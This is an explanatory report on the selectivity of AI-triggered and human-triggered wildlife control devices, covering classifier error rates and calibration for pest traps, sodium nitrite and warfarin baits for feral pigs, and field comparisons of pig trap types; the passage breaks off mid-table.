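How much each mistake matters depends partly on whether insects can suffer, which scientists dispute. If they can't, shooting a harmless midge matters mainly for its effect on other species, and the chief concern would be the loss of pollinators. If they can, every death matters to some degree, including a mosquito's, and so does the method of killing. In the 2016 experiments, a 3-watt pulse killed few mosquitoes immediately. Three-quarters woke from the anaesthetic unable to stand or fly properly, and died over the following day. A shorter 8.5-watt pulse killed many immediately, but more powerful lasers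 cost more.

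## How often will a device pick the wrong animal?

The share of strikes that hit the wrong animal depends not only on the device's error rate but also on how often target animals pass and which other species live nearby, so a machine that is safe at one site can be dangerous at another.

### The same mistakes, divided by different totals

The Felixers that Pedler and colleagues tested at Sturt National Park fired at 11 of roughly 16,300 passes by something other than a cat or fox, a specificity of 99.93%. Those 11 mistakes were still 3.6% of the devices' 304 firings.

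A manager who wants to know what a machine will hit needs the share of firings, but that share does not carry over from one site to another. It depends on this relationship:

correct strikes ÷ wrong strikes = (sensitivity ÷ false-strike rate) × (target passes ÷ non-target passes)

The false-strike rate is 100% minus the specificity. At Sturt, the devices were about 380 times as likely to fire at a passing cat or fox as at anything else that passed. Because other passes outnumbered those by cats and foxes 14 to 1, the devices fired correctly about 27 times for each wrong firing. The table shows how the same devices would have performed with fewer cats and foxes and everything else unchanged.

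| Cat and fox passes | Correct firings | Wrong firings | Share of firings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,148, as at Sturt | 293 | 11 | 3.6% |
| A tenth as many | 29 | 11 | 27% |
| A hundredth as many | 3 | 11 | 79% |

The specificity is 99.93% in every row.

Something like the bottom row happened at Sturt itself. When the team moved Felixers into a fenced reserve to hunt single intruding cats, the machines recorded 1,901 events, of which only seven were cats. They fired twice, once at a cat and once at a bilby. Specificity was 99.95%, slightly better than in the trial as a whole, yet half the firings were wrong. Two firings are too few to estimate a rate, and staff had contributed to the mistake by smoothing the ground in front of the machine to look for cat tracks. Still, such a mistake is unsurprising where bilbies pass 163 times and cats seven.

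As a pest control programme makes its target rarer, a larger share of its devices' strikes will hit the wrong animal. The number of wrong strikes per night need not rise, but there will be more of them for each cat killed. The places with the fewest cats are also often where managers have released the most vulnerable native animals.

Specificity can also look good because most of the non-target events in a trial were easy to rule out. Small rodents, vehicles and events with no visible animal made up 70% of the non-target events at Sturt, and a hopping mouse is far too short to break a beam set at the height of a cat's body. Leaving these events out triples the false-strike rate to about 0.2%. For kangaroos passing a machine in standard mode, the rate was 2.25%. In Tasmania, Rickards and colleagues found rates of 0.19% for spotted-tailed quolls and 23.1% for devils. A device has a different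 specificity for each species, and the overall figure is an average weighted by how often each species passed.

### What a clean record proves

The AI model of the Felixer made no mistakes at Sturt, but only over 601 trap-nights. The older models made 11 mistakes in 4,723 trap-nights. At that rate, a device would make 1.4 mistakes on average in 601 trap-nights, and would make none about a quarter of the time by chance (e^−1.4 ≈ 0.25). Leaving out the nights when machines were broken barely changes the result.

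As a rule of thumb, a device that makes no mistakes in n independent trials could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 3/n. This is because a device with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no mistakes in n trials, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The AI model made no mistakes in 601 trap-nights, so its error rate could plausibly be as high as one mistake every 200 trap-nights, about twice the older models' rate. The trial therefore cannot rule out that the AI model makes more mistakes than the models it replaces. Showing with the same confidence that it makes fewer would take nearly 1,300 trap-nights without a mistake.

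The same rule applies to the other clean records in these trials.

| Record without a mistake | Number | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern quolls passing Felixers in Tasmania | 154 passes | 1.9% |
| People passing Felixers at Sturt | 273 passes | 1.1% |
| Chuditch passing Felixers in Western Australia | 503 passes | 0.6% |
| Captive kea at the AT520-AI | 2,000 images | 0.15% |

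The kea figure is probably the least reliable, although it looks the best, because the rule applies to independent trials and many of the images show the same few birds. If the images came from 40 visits, and the classifier tended to get all the images from a visit right or all of them wrong, the highest plausible error rate would be about 7%.

### How sure should a trap be before it strikes?

Suppose a trap's software puts the probability that the animal in front of it is a target at p. Let B be the benefit of killing a target and H the harm of killing something else. On average, striking gains pB and costs (1 − p)H. It is worth doing when pB is larger than (1 − p)H, which means when

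p > H ÷ (H + B)

Every threshold therefore implies a ratio of harm to benefit.

| Threshold | A wrong kill is as bad as this many right kills are good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The AT520-AI's default of 80% makes sense if wrongly killing a bird is four times as bad as killing a rat is good. The Multi-trap's usual 95% implies a ratio of 19. Testing the classifier can't show which ratio is right, because that depends on how much people value a kiwi, a neighbour's cat or one rat fewer. A manufacturer that sets a default threshold makes this value judgement for every user who doesn't change it.

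The benefit B also depends on what happens if the trap doesn't fire. A stoat that walks away may return the next day, in which case little is lost by waiting and the threshold can be high. The last stoat on an island may not come near a trap again for months, which is a reason to accept a lower threshold.

The harm of killing the wrong animal also depends on its species, which a single threshold ignores. Suppose one animal is 85% likely to be a rat and 15% likely to be a mouse, while another is 85% likely to be a rat and 15% a young kiwi. Both pass an 80% threshold, but only the first is worth striking if a kiwi matters a hundred times as much as a rat. A better rule would be to multiply the probability of each possible species by the harm of killing it, add the results, and strike only if the total is smaller than the expected benefit. The AT520-AI's lock, which shuts the trap after it identifies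 a kea or weka, is a simple step in this direction.

In *Standing on Open Shoulders*, Fergus (2026) discusses the same asymmetry for a hypothetical British trap that kills introduced grey squirrels but must spare protected red ones. Labelling a grey squirrel as red means the trap misses a target, while labelling a red squirrel as grey exposes a protected animal to harm. Fergus recommends that such a device act only when the software's confidence is very high, and otherwise default to the safe action.

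The parks service restricted most of the Sturt trial to conservative mode. Applying the standard-mode rates to the animals that passed in conservative mode suggests that standard mode would have fired at about 180 more cats and 18 more kangaroos. The restriction therefore prevented roughly ten shots at cats for each shot at a kangaroo, and the gel would probably not have harmed the kangaroo. That was far too cautious if kangaroos were the only concern, but the parks service could not have known these rates beforehand and had other species to consider. The same caution would be much easier to defend in the reserve with the bilbies.

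### When 95% does not mean 95%

The threshold rule requires a probability, but a classifier produces a score. The score can be treated as a probability only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that about 80 of every 100 labels with a score of 80% are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, in which case fewer than 80 are right.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Dussert, Chamaillé-Jammes and colleagues (2023) measured how closely the confidence scores of five neural networks matched their accuracy on wildlife pictures from the Pyrenees, the Alps and Portugal, all kept out of the training data. They sorted the pictures into bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share of labels that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of pictures in each band, is called the expected calibration error.

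On the Portuguese pictures, this error was 2.4% for the best network and 34% for the worst, which was the only one of the five light enough to run inside a camera. Forest traps have to run their classifiers on battery power, so they may face the same trade-off between a small network and a low error. Dussert and colleagues did not test any trap's software, but their result is a good reason not to treat a trap's 95% score as a probability until somebody has checked it.

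The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them into percentages. In a classifier with two classes, a constant of 2 turns a score of 95% into 81%. Using a single constant for all three regions reduced the calibration error by 38% on average. Somebody still has to label a set of pictures to find the constant. With two classes, scaling also leaves the pictures in the same order from lowest score to highest, so the classifier gets no better at telling a rat from a weka.

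A low average error can also hide a problem with a rare species. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a well-trained classifier gives most pictures high scores, so the lower score bands contain few pictures and barely affect the average. A species that appears in one picture in a thousand also barely affects the average, however badly the classifier scores that species.

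Calibration can fail simply because targets are rarer in the field than in the test pictures. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a set in which half the pictures show cats, a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the animal is a cat. At Sturt, cats and foxes made up about one event in 15. At that frequency, the classifier would still score each picture the same, but a score of 95% would mean odds of about 1.3 to 1, a probability of only 57%. If cats were ten times rarer still, the probability would be 12%.

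A threshold that suits one place may therefore be wrong for another. The same may be true of software that identifies birds by their calls, because *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) reports that the software's calibration varies from one setting to the next.

### Three looks at the same bird

According to Predator Free NZ, the Multi-trap fires only after three identifications, each usually made with about 95% confidence. Errors tend to repeat, as they did with the waxeyes at Bluff Hill, because the pictures show the same animal within a short time, in the same light and often in the same posture. All three identifications are therefore more likely to be wrong than if the errors were independent, in which case a 5% chance of error each time would make all three wrong 1 time in 8,000 (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05).

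Only three of Fergus's test pictures showed red squirrels. All three came from one sequence, and the classifier labelled them all as grey. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* describes cameras that take three pictures one second apart. It also describes software that misidentified one tussock of grass as an echidna, and taking more pictures of that tussock would not have corrected the error.

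Suppose 4% of the birds visiting a trap look like rats from the camera's angle, and the classifier misidentifies them in nine pictures out of ten. It misidentifies the other birds in about 1.5% of pictures. The overall error rate is about 5% per picture, but three pictures in a row are wrong in about 3% of visits, or one visit in 34, compared with one in 8,000 if the errors were independent.

Long visits add to the risk unless the three identifications have to be consecutive. Even if errors were independent and occurred in only 2% of pictures, a bird that stayed for 60 pictures would have about a 12% chance of being misidentified at least three times. Kea are a particular concern because they like to play with traps.

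The reliability of a confidence score also depends on how the software combines the pictures in a sequence. Dussert and colleagues found that using the highest score made the networks overconfident, while averaging the percentages made them underconfident. Averaging the raw outputs before converting them into a percentage gave the best calibration, and accuracy nearly as good as any other method's. Counting how often the score passes a threshold ignores the scores below it, so this method probably causes some overconfidence too.

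Adding a different kind of measurement would usually help more than taking another picture. Fergus describes a proposed feeder that would give fertility-control bait to grey squirrels and open only for animals weighing more than 450 grams. Its designers expect that limit to exclude every red squirrel and admit over 90% of greys. An animal's weight does not depend on the light or the camera angle, so a scale and a camera would seldom make the same mistake.

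### New places and rare animals

Classifiers usually do worse at sites that were not in their training pictures. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) explains that they tend to learn features specific to each camera as well as features of the animals. A fixed camera photographs the same background for months, and a network can rely on that background to identify the animal.

Fergus tested a British classifier on held-back pictures from its training sites and on pictures from a separate citizen-science project. Its average score across species, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1, was 0.99 on the first set and about 0.85 on the second. In the second set, the software reported an animal in 30% of the 2,857 empty pictures, most often a cat. Partly for that reason, only 62% of the pictures it labelled as cats showed one, so a feral cat trap that fired on that label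 would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

Fergus then built a version on a newer network. It mislabelled fewer animals as cats, but it still reported an animal in the same 848 empty pictures, because Fergus had not changed the earlier step that finds the animal in the picture. The newer version also labelled 242 pictures as muntjac, a small deer, all incorrectly. The set contained only three pictures of muntjac, and the software labelled all three as something else.

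The largest recent comparison covers 546 camera traps. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose wildlife classifier without adapting it to each site. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 of the cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. They list as an open question how to predict where such a model will work.

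The researchers had also made the task easier by giving the classifier a list of the species expected at each camera. When they instead gave it all 1,096 categories in the study for ten cameras, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. This matters for traps because a list of expected species may leave out a stray pet or a newly arrived species.

Training the classifier on pictures from the site itself raised its accuracy at those ten cameras to 88.3%. But Jeon and colleagues had left out species with fewer than ten pictures in a period of about a month. When they put these species back, the site-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 66.8%, below the 73.1% of the version with no local training. They suspect it had adapted too closely to the common animals. *Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) also reports low precision and poor sensitivity for rare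 or nocturnal species, and a trap's most important non-target animals are often both rare and nocturnal.

A classifier can do well at new sites. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for a model of African wildlife on pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which came from its training sites. Three alternatives scored between 53% and 56% on the same pictures. The most accurate model most often confused similar species, such as spotted hyenas and jackals, often in infrared pictures taken at night.

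However, accuracy is a poor guide to which of these models would make the safest trigger, because a trap can be set not to fire when the answer is vague. One of the alternatives, Google's SpeciesNet, lost most of its marks by giving vague answers such as "bovidae family", but when it named a species, it was right 93.6% of the time. The 90% model was right in about 92% of the pictures in which it found an animal. A vague answer can be good enough for a first sort of survey pictures, but not for alerting staff to a particular species.

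Lethal devices have some advantages over the general camera traps in these studies. The camera in an AT520-AI is always pointed at the same bait cup from the same distance, and the older Felixers do not use pictures to identify animals. But the AT520-AI's labels were still unreliable at Bluff Hill, so these advantages do not replace local testing.

### What a safety test should contain

The test should take place where managers plan to use the device, or somewhere with the same animals. The device should run in photo-only mode with the final software and settings, for long enough to cover different seasons and conditions. Fergus likewise recommends checking a classifier on local pictures of the non-target species before a device acts on its labels.

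People should label the pictures independently, including those the software considers empty, and the reference labels should be checked too. When Fergus looked at 48 pictures that had been labelled empty but in which the software had reported an animal, at least five did contain one. The results should list each non-target species separately and count visits, not pictures. They should also give the share of would-be strikes that were correct, which is the most direct check on whether the threshold means what it appears to.

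Testers should decide in advance what error rate they would accept. Showing that the rate for one species is below 1% takes about 300 visits without a mistake, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A rare species will never make that many visits. Tests on captive animals can help, but managers may also need physical protection that does not depend on the classifier, such as a baffle or a raised trap.

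An error rate is easier to understand as a number of animals. If a kiwi visits each of 100 traps once a month, that makes 1,200 visits a year. An error rate of 1% would kill about 12 kiwi a year, and a rate of 0.1% about one. The testers should repeat the calculation for the end of the programme, when few targets are left and a larger share of the strikes will hit the wrong animal.

Photo-only mode cannot show what happens after a strike, so a smaller live trial should follow, in which staff search for the animals the device hits.

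A device needs to be tested again after each software update, because an update can make recognition worse. The Felixers at Sturt received 11 upgrades during the trial. Jeon and colleagues compared updating a classifier with leaving it alone, using equal numbers of cases where updating helped and where it hurt. Updating raised accuracy from 65% to 90% in the cases where it helped and cut it from 86% to 65% in the others. The simple rules they tried for telling these cases apart did no better than chance.

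## Can poison be aimed at feral pigs without recognising each animal?

Feral pigs are stronger than most animals that eat the same food, and some poisons kill them at unusually low doses. Two baits, one containing sodium nitrite and the other warfarin, rely on these differences instead of a classifier. A heavy lid or door keeps weaker animals out of the feeder, and the poison is supposed to do less harm to any that get in. Nobody approves each death, though a person chooses the site and the night for baiting.

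Managers want a bait because hunting rarely keeps up with the growth of pig populations. *Field evaluation of low-dose warfarin baits to control wild pigs* (Poché, Poché and colleagues, 2018) cites estimates that pig numbers can grow by 86% a year, while sport hunters kill about 23%.

### How sodium nitrite kills a pig

Nitrite converts haemoglobin, which carries oxygen in the blood, into methaemoglobin, which cannot, so a poisoned animal can suffocate while still breathing. Pigs have little of the enzyme that slowly converts methaemoglobin back. In a pen test described in *A Systematic Literature Review on Depopulation Methods for Swine*, 53 of 56 wild pigs died within three hours of eating nitrite bait. The review lists vomiting, laboured breathing and seizures among the signs of poisoning. PestSmart's *NATSOP-PIG006 National Standard Operating Procedure* (2024) compares the effect to carbon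 monoxide poisoning and cites an assessment that rated nitrite more humane than 1080.

*HOGGONE® meSN® Feral Pig Bait*, a brochure from the manufacturer, Animal Control Technologies Australia, says that most other animals have more of the enzyme that protects against nitrite than pigs do. *Efficacy and risks from a modified sodium nitrite toxic bait* (Snow, Wishart and colleagues, 2021) notes that later tests found deer, raccoons and small birds sensitive to nitrite too, although early developers had thought the enzyme difference made it ideal for pigs. The difference explains why nitrite kills pigs but doesn't protect other species, so most of their protection has to come from the feeder.

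Nitrite also tastes strongly of salt. The manufacturer therefore coats the particles in a polymer that hides the taste and dissolves in the stomach, according to the *2022 Supplement to the Environmental Assessment* from the US agriculture department (USDA APHIS). Without a good coating, a pig may stop eating before it has swallowed a lethal dose, or drop the bait on the ground. Pigs break nitrite down quickly, so their carcasses pose little risk to scavengers.

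### Training pigs to open a feeder

The feeder used in the nitrite trials has two troughs, back to back, under hinged lids. Magnets hold the lids shut with about 13 kilograms of resistance. Once a large pig has pushed a lid free, smaller pigs can lift it, and a dozen pigs can feed at once. A door that is hard to open can also keep out pigs. Snow and colleagues cite another feeder, with guillotine doors weighted to about 8 kilograms, that reduced feeding by 66%.

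Pigs need about ten days to learn how to use the feeder. Staff put grain on the ground for five nights, bring in the feeder with its lids propped open, and then close the lids over non-poisonous bait. They load the poison on about the eleventh night and leave it for one night. They check camera pictures every day throughout and choose sites that sounders (social groups of pigs, usually sows and their young) visit regularly. Unlike most people laying bait, they therefore have a good idea which group will eat the poison.

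### The birds that ate the crumbs

The US agriculture department ran the country's first field trial of nitrite bait in Texas in early 2018. The bait killed 109 pigs, and transmitters on 38 animals suggested that about 66% of the local pigs had died. Cameras showed no other species taking bait from the feeders, but searchers found 171 birds and 8 raccoons dead near 14 bait sites, according to Southeast AgNet's *APHIS Wildlife Services Conducts First Field Trial of Feral Swine Toxic Bait* (2018). These animals, which outnumbered the dead pigs, had eaten bait that the pigs dropped.

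The pigs had dropped an average of 1.05 kilograms per site, or 3.7% of the bait. Snow and colleagues suspect that the pigs could taste the nitrite and that the loose bait was easy to scoop out. Eighteen days of free corn had probably attracted birds as well.

The department postponed further trials while researchers and the manufacturer changed the bait. They halved the nitrite to 5%, doubled the coating, replaced crushed grain with flour and pressed the bait into trays. Staff also fed corn for fewer days and set up the feeders 10 to 30 metres from where the corn had been.

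The table compares the 2018 trial with four smaller ones that used the new bait. The last is from *Deterring non-target birds from toxic bait sites for wild pigs* (Snow, Halseth and colleagues, 2021).

| Trial | Poisoned sites | Dead pigs | Estimated reduction in pigs | Other animals found dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, early 2018 | 14 | 109 | 66% | 171 birds, 8 raccoons |
| Queensland, December 2018 | 14 | 68 | 90% | 3 ravens |
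| Alabama, August 2019 | 5 | 53 | 76% | 2 opossums |
| Texas, March 2020 | 5 | 40 | 82% | 35 birds |
| Texas, July 2020 | 10 | 139 | 91% | 2 mice |

Searchers found about 23 dead pigs for each dead animal of another species after the bait was used in Queensland, but barely more than one after the same bait was used in Texas in March 2020. The difference was mainly due to flocks of small seed-eating birds, mostly dark-eyed juncos, gathering in Texas before their spring migration.

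Snow and colleagues report that the changes cut spillage 19-fold, to 55.5 grams per site. They measured this only in Queensland, where they collected the spilled bait, which may also have saved some birds. In Alabama and Texas, they left it on the ground to see the worst case. If the Texas pigs spilled as much as those in Queensland, each site had about one thirty-eighth as much nitrite on the ground as in 2018. But bird deaths fell only from about 12 to 7 per site. Because a crumb can kill a small bird, reducing the total spillage saves fewer birds than one might expect.

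They also report no detectable effect on the bird population visiting the Texas sites. This is weak reassurance, because their model's best estimate is a fall of about 70% in bird visits relative to unpoisoned sites. With only five poisoned sites, the plausible range is from a 95% fall to a 77% rise.

#### Scaring birds away

Since pigs mostly feed at night and birds arrive in the morning, researchers looked for a way to protect spilled bait between dawn and the arrival of staff. In Colorado, Snow and colleagues tested four deterrents at sites baited with birdseed. A fan-driven inflatable tube that whips about cut bird visits by 96%. A metal grate that let crumbs fall through cut them by 86%, but the real bait stuck to the top and pigs began to avoid standing on it. A repellent spray made no difference.

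The researchers then ran the inflatable tubes at five of the ten Texas sites in July 2020, starting an hour before first light. No birds died at any site, because the juncos had left for the summer. The trial is good evidence for baiting in summer, but it couldn't show whether the tubes save birds. Pig visits fell by 83% at sites with a tube and by 99.7% at those without, though with only five sites in each group the difference may be due to chance.

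Larger summer trials in Texas and Alabama in 2021 reduced pig numbers by 91% with no non-target deaths, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *International Partnership Focuses on Innovative New Tool to Reduce Feral Swine Damage*. The department planned a further trial in Texas in March 2023, when the migrating birds were back, to show that the scare devices worked in the risky season. It found an average of 5.2 dead birds per bait site.

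### Warfarin, a slower poison

Warfarin, which doctors prescribe to prevent blood clots, stops the body from making clotting factors that depend on vitamin K. An animal that eats enough of it bleeds internally. Symptoms take days to appear, so pigs keep coming back to the bait.

The American product, Kaput Feral Hog Bait, contains 0.005% warfarin, a fifth of the concentration in commercial rat baits. Poché and colleagues give an LD50 of 3 milligrams per kilogram for pigs and 50 to 100 for rats. A 50-kilogram pig would reach its LD50 after eating 3 kilograms of bait, while a 10-kilogram dog, with an LD50 of 50, would have to eat 10 kilograms. Body chemistry therefore provides some selectivity, but these are single-dose figures and the bait works by repeated feeding, so they probably understate the danger to a dog or raccoon that returns every night.

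Poché and colleagues work at Genesis Laboratories, which is affiliated with the bait's manufacturer. In 2015 they put out warfarin bait for about four weeks on two plots in north Texas, each of about 8 square kilometres, and non-poisonous bait on a third. All 14 tagged pigs in their analysis died on the plot with 0.005% warfarin, but only 8 of 15 died where the bait was twice as strong. The researchers suggest that pigs liked the stronger bait less and that rough ground made it hard to place feeders. They also acknowledge that tagged pigs from the same group may have fed together, which makes the 14 deaths weaker evidence that the bait works than if each pig had fed independently.

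The paper's summary attributes 35 pig deaths to warfarin, but the detailed results support only 28. Of the other seven pigs, hunters had shot two, and five died on the unpoisoned plot, four of them in a flood.

In 97 searches, the team found no other animals that warfarin had killed. Raccoons opened the 4.5-kilogram doors six times in 35 visits while the poison was out, but the team found none dead. Pigs spilled less than 700 grams of bait across both plots, containing about 44 milligrams of warfarin. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers warfarin virtually non-toxic to birds, so the spilled bait was much less dangerous to birds than nitrite bait.

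#### Bears at the feeder

In 2017, wildlife officials in Louisiana tested the HogStopper, the feeder that Kaput's manufacturer recommends, in black bear country. They filled ten feeders with corn and left the doors open for three weeks, then closed them for another three (Duguay, Davidson and colleagues, 2020, *Field Evaluation of a Commercial Feeder to Control Wild Pigs*).

| Animal | Encounters in which it fed from a closed feeder |
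|---|---|
| Pig | 39 |
| Black bear | 72 |
| Raccoon | 161 |

Pigs accounted for only one in seven of these encounters. The bears bent back the lids of the lighter feeders and pulled the securing pins out of the heavier ones, and raccoons climbed in after them. In an earlier pilot study, a bear had lifted the door. The researchers had chosen places with bears and used a raspberry scent to attract them, so results should be better at other sites. A stronger lid might stop the break-ins, though it would not stop a bear from lifting the door.

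The feeders also failed to feed most of the pigs. Pigs visited eight closed feeders but ate from only one, where a single large male always lifted the door. Pigs spilled corn in 37 of the 39 encounters. The same pigs have to eat warfarin day after day for it to work, so a sounder that won't open the door will survive, however sensitive it is to the poison.

#### Why hunters objected

A pig takes 7.5 to 9.5 days to die after first eating warfarin, and a hunter may shoot and eat it in that time. *Is Kaput Kaput* (2017), in The Wildlife Professional, reported that critics also feared the poison would reach waterways and scavengers such as bald eagles.

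The highest residue that Poché and colleagues measured in a pig's liver was 8.06 milligrams per kilogram. At that level, a 10-kilogram dog would have to eat more than 62 kilograms of liver to reach its LD50. A single meal is therefore unlikely to kill a dog, although repeated meals might still harm it.

The bait contains a dye that turns a pig's fat blue to warn hunters, but the warning works only if the person butchering the pig knows what the colour means. Tomascik, writing for the Texas Farm Bureau, says the colour deepens over time. A pig shot soon after its first meal of bait may therefore show little blue, though it will also have eaten little poison.

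### Where the baits are legal

Australia and the United States have approved different baits. Until 2019, the only poisons approved for killing pigs in Australia were 1080 and yellow phosphorus. That year the APVMA, Australia's pesticide regulator, registered the nitrite bait HOGGONE. According to PestSmart, users must put it in the manufacturer's feeder, the Hog Bait Box.

In the United States, the EPA has not approved nitrite for feral pigs. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Chemical Control* says the agency rejected it after reviewing data from trials completed in 2021, and that nobody has yet solved the problem of crumbling bait. Louisiana State University patented its own nitrite bait in August 2023, and LSU AgCenter reports that the university is preparing to seek a federal permit for initial trials.

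The EPA registered the pig poison Kaput in 2017, but within months its manufacturer withdrew it from Texas. Knight (2017) reported in *Wild pig poison manufacturer pulls out of Texas market* that the company faced an injunction and a bill that would have required testing in the state. In *Evaluation of a warfarin bait for controlling invasive wild pigs (Sus scrofa)*, Beasley, Clontz and colleagues (2021) still thought the bait needed better feeders, a better taste and more research before widespread use.

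The Texas legislature then ordered a two-year study, which found that careful use of the bait reduced pig numbers. Texas registered Kaput for use by licensed applicators only on 1 February 2024, according to the Texas Department of Agriculture's *Commissioner Sid Miller Renews His Support for Newly Registered Feral Hog Bait*. *Texas and Oklahoma Approve New Toxicant for Feral Hog Control* reports that Oklahoma followed. Arkansas has proposed allowing it too. In the Arkansas Department of Agriculture's *Public Comments Summary*, a rancher supported the proposal in December 2025, and another resident objected that nobody can control or recover poisoned bait and animals once they are in the landscape.

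### Would a camera on the feeder help?

A lid responds only to force, so a bear can open any lid that a large pig can. In principle, a classifier could keep the feeder shut when a bear arrives. Becky McPeake and Rachel Lipsey of the University of Arkansas tested a feeder of this kind, the WiseEye, at a golf club between October 2018 and April 2019. They filled six feeders with corn instead of poison and set them to open for deer and close for raccoons and crows.

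The Wildlife Society reported that the software usually recognised deer, but it also labelled Lipsey as a deer while she was bending down to cut plants, and it apparently mistook a dog for a bear. Raccoons put up with electric shocks from the feeder and learned to pry the closed doors open, so recognising them would not be enough to keep them out. McPeake would not yet use the feeder for poison. The report gives no error rates and the test did not involve pigs, so it is little help in estimating how often such a feeder would let in the wrong animal.

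Charlton's Sentinel, the camera-controlled bait dispenser for wild dogs and foxes, has been tested more thoroughly, but also without poison. There seems to be no published trial of a classifier-controlled feeder that gives pigs poisoned bait.

In a prototype built by Louisiana State University, a camera sends an alert when pigs are feeding, and somebody watching on a phone can release up to 20 baits, Rice Farming reports. A person therefore decides on each release of bait, but not on each pig that eats it.

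A sturdy door with a camera would probably be more selective than either alone, but even a perfect classifier would not have saved the birds in Texas. The door would have opened correctly for the pigs at the feeder, and the birds ate the crumbs hours later.

A camera could still help those birds if staff used it before putting out poison. In the trials in Queensland, Alabama and Texas, Snow and colleagues' cameras photographed other species at the bait sites 82% as often as pigs. The researchers deliberately ignored the other species when choosing sites because they wanted a realistic test. A manager could instead put no poison in any feeder where the photos show flocks of small birds.

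## What changes when a person must press the button?

Feral pig traps are the best-documented wildlife devices with a human in the loop. Researchers have compared traps that a person closes with traps that the pigs trigger themselves, which gives some idea of the benefits and drawbacks of requiring a person's approval.

### From bait to button

A trapper first puts out corn and a trail camera and counts the pigs that come. The trapper then builds a trap around or above the bait and lets the pigs get used to feeding there.

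In *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Corral Traps, Drop Nets and Suspended Traps*, Gaskamp, Gee and colleagues (2021) describe an early phone-operated trap. They hoisted a steel-mesh cage, 4.9 metres square, about a metre off the ground so that pigs could walk under it from any side. When a webcam detected movement, a computer texted the trapper, who checked the live video, turned on an infrared light if necessary, and dropped the cage. Other phone-operated traps are corrals, which stand on the ground and have a gate that the trapper closes remotely.

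The aim is to catch the whole sounder at once. With a tripwire, the first pig to touch the wire may shut the gate while others are still outside. The pigs left outside keep breeding and may learn to avoid traps, as Kilgo, Vukovich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Assessing whole-sounder removal versus traditional control for reducing invasive wild pig populations*. Sounders are also territorial, so removing every member may leave their range empty for a while.

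### The Oklahoma comparison

Gaskamp and colleagues caught 601 pigs on ranches in southern Oklahoma between 2010 and 2012.

| Trap | What triggered it | Pigs caught | Share of estimated population removed | Person-hours per pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended trap | A person, by phone | 245 | 88.1% | 0.64 |
| Drop net | A person at the site | 296 | 85.7% | 1.9 |
| Corral trap | A pig, by tripwire | 60 | 48.5% | 2.3 |

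The population shares are less precise than they look. They are the proportion of individually recognisable pigs, photographed before trapping began, that the traps later caught. The corral traps caught 20 of 39 such pigs.

The corral traps differed from the other two in shape as well as trigger. Pigs regularly walked under the nets and suspended cages within a day but hesitated to enter the corrals, perhaps because of the fencing and narrow gates. The low figure for corral traps could therefore reflect their shape as much as the absence of a person to trigger them.

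Comparing drop nets with suspended traps is more informative, because both had open sides and a human operator. They removed similar shares of the population, but the suspended traps took a third as much labour, largely because nobody had to sit near them. However, Gaskamp and colleagues did not count the time trappers spent watching their phones. The suspended traps made 30 captures, so watching would have cancelled out the saving only if it took more than about ten hours per capture. That seems unlikely with a system that sends alerts, but possible if someone watched the video all night. Two of the researchers hold patents on animal traps, which is another reason to look at other trials.

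### Is it the person or the trap?

Kilgo and colleagues randomly assigned five areas of a large federal site in South Carolina to phone-operated traps and five to traditional control, mainly traps triggered by pigs, plus some hunting with dogs. After a year, pig density had fallen by 53% in the areas with phone-operated traps and by 33% in the traditional areas. It fell in all five areas with phone-operated traps, by between 33% and 65%. In the traditional areas, the results ranged from a 64% fall to a 115% rise.

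Here too, the groups differed in more than the trigger. The crews with phone-operated traps put out bait for one to two weeks beforehand and shot pigs that refused to enter. The contractors with traditional traps did no such baiting. Better preparation could explain some of the gap.

Based on the totals Kilgo and colleagues report, phone-operated traps and traditional control took about the same time per pig. The phone-operated programme removed 976 pigs in 1,038 hours, or 0.94 per hour, and traditional control removed 472 in 540 hours, or 0.87 per hour. However, the published rates are 0.69 pigs per person-hour for phone-operated traps and 1.82 for traditional traps. These rates are probably averages across areas, which a few quick catches can greatly affect. Crews with phone-operated traps drove about 8 kilometres per pig, compared with 40 for traditional control.

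*Evaluation of common trap types for capturing wild pigs* (Taylor, Buxton and Beasley, University of Georgia, 2025) compares corral traps, drop traps and passive nets, using records from 31 professional trappers in four southeastern states. A person triggered all of the drop traps and nearly all of the corral traps. Passive nets have no trigger; pigs push under the loose lower edge to reach the bait and cannot easily get out.

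Steele reports in *Wild Pig Management and the Science Behind Trapping* that, across 867 captures, every type of trap caught at least 88% of the pigs the trapper was after. The time spent per pig did not differ between trap types. This is the best evidence that a trap can catch most of a sounder without a person choosing when to trigger it. A passive net never has to close, so pigs that arrive late can still enter.

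Pinkston (2024), in *Rethinking Our Approach to Wild Pig Control Data and Field Tasks*, reached the opposite conclusion on a 20-square-kilometre property in Georgia. Corral and suspended traps that Pinkston closed by phone caught 86% to 97% of the pigs present, while a passive net caught 65%. But the net was little more than half as wide as the corrals, and Pinkston used it only 12 times. Pinkston works in the hog-control trade, and the test is hard for others to repeat because the method used to prepare the pigs for the most successful trap is confidential.

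*Trap evaluation to optimize wild pig removal efforts in remote settings* (Lavelle, Snow and colleagues, 2025) describes trapping in a Hawaiian forest where no one could trigger traps remotely because there was no phone coverage. Passive nets and tripwired traps caught 435 pigs and cut the estimated population from 485 to 86.

| Trial | Person triggered the trap | No person triggered the trap | What else differed |
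|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | 86–88% of population removed | 49% removed | Shape of trap |
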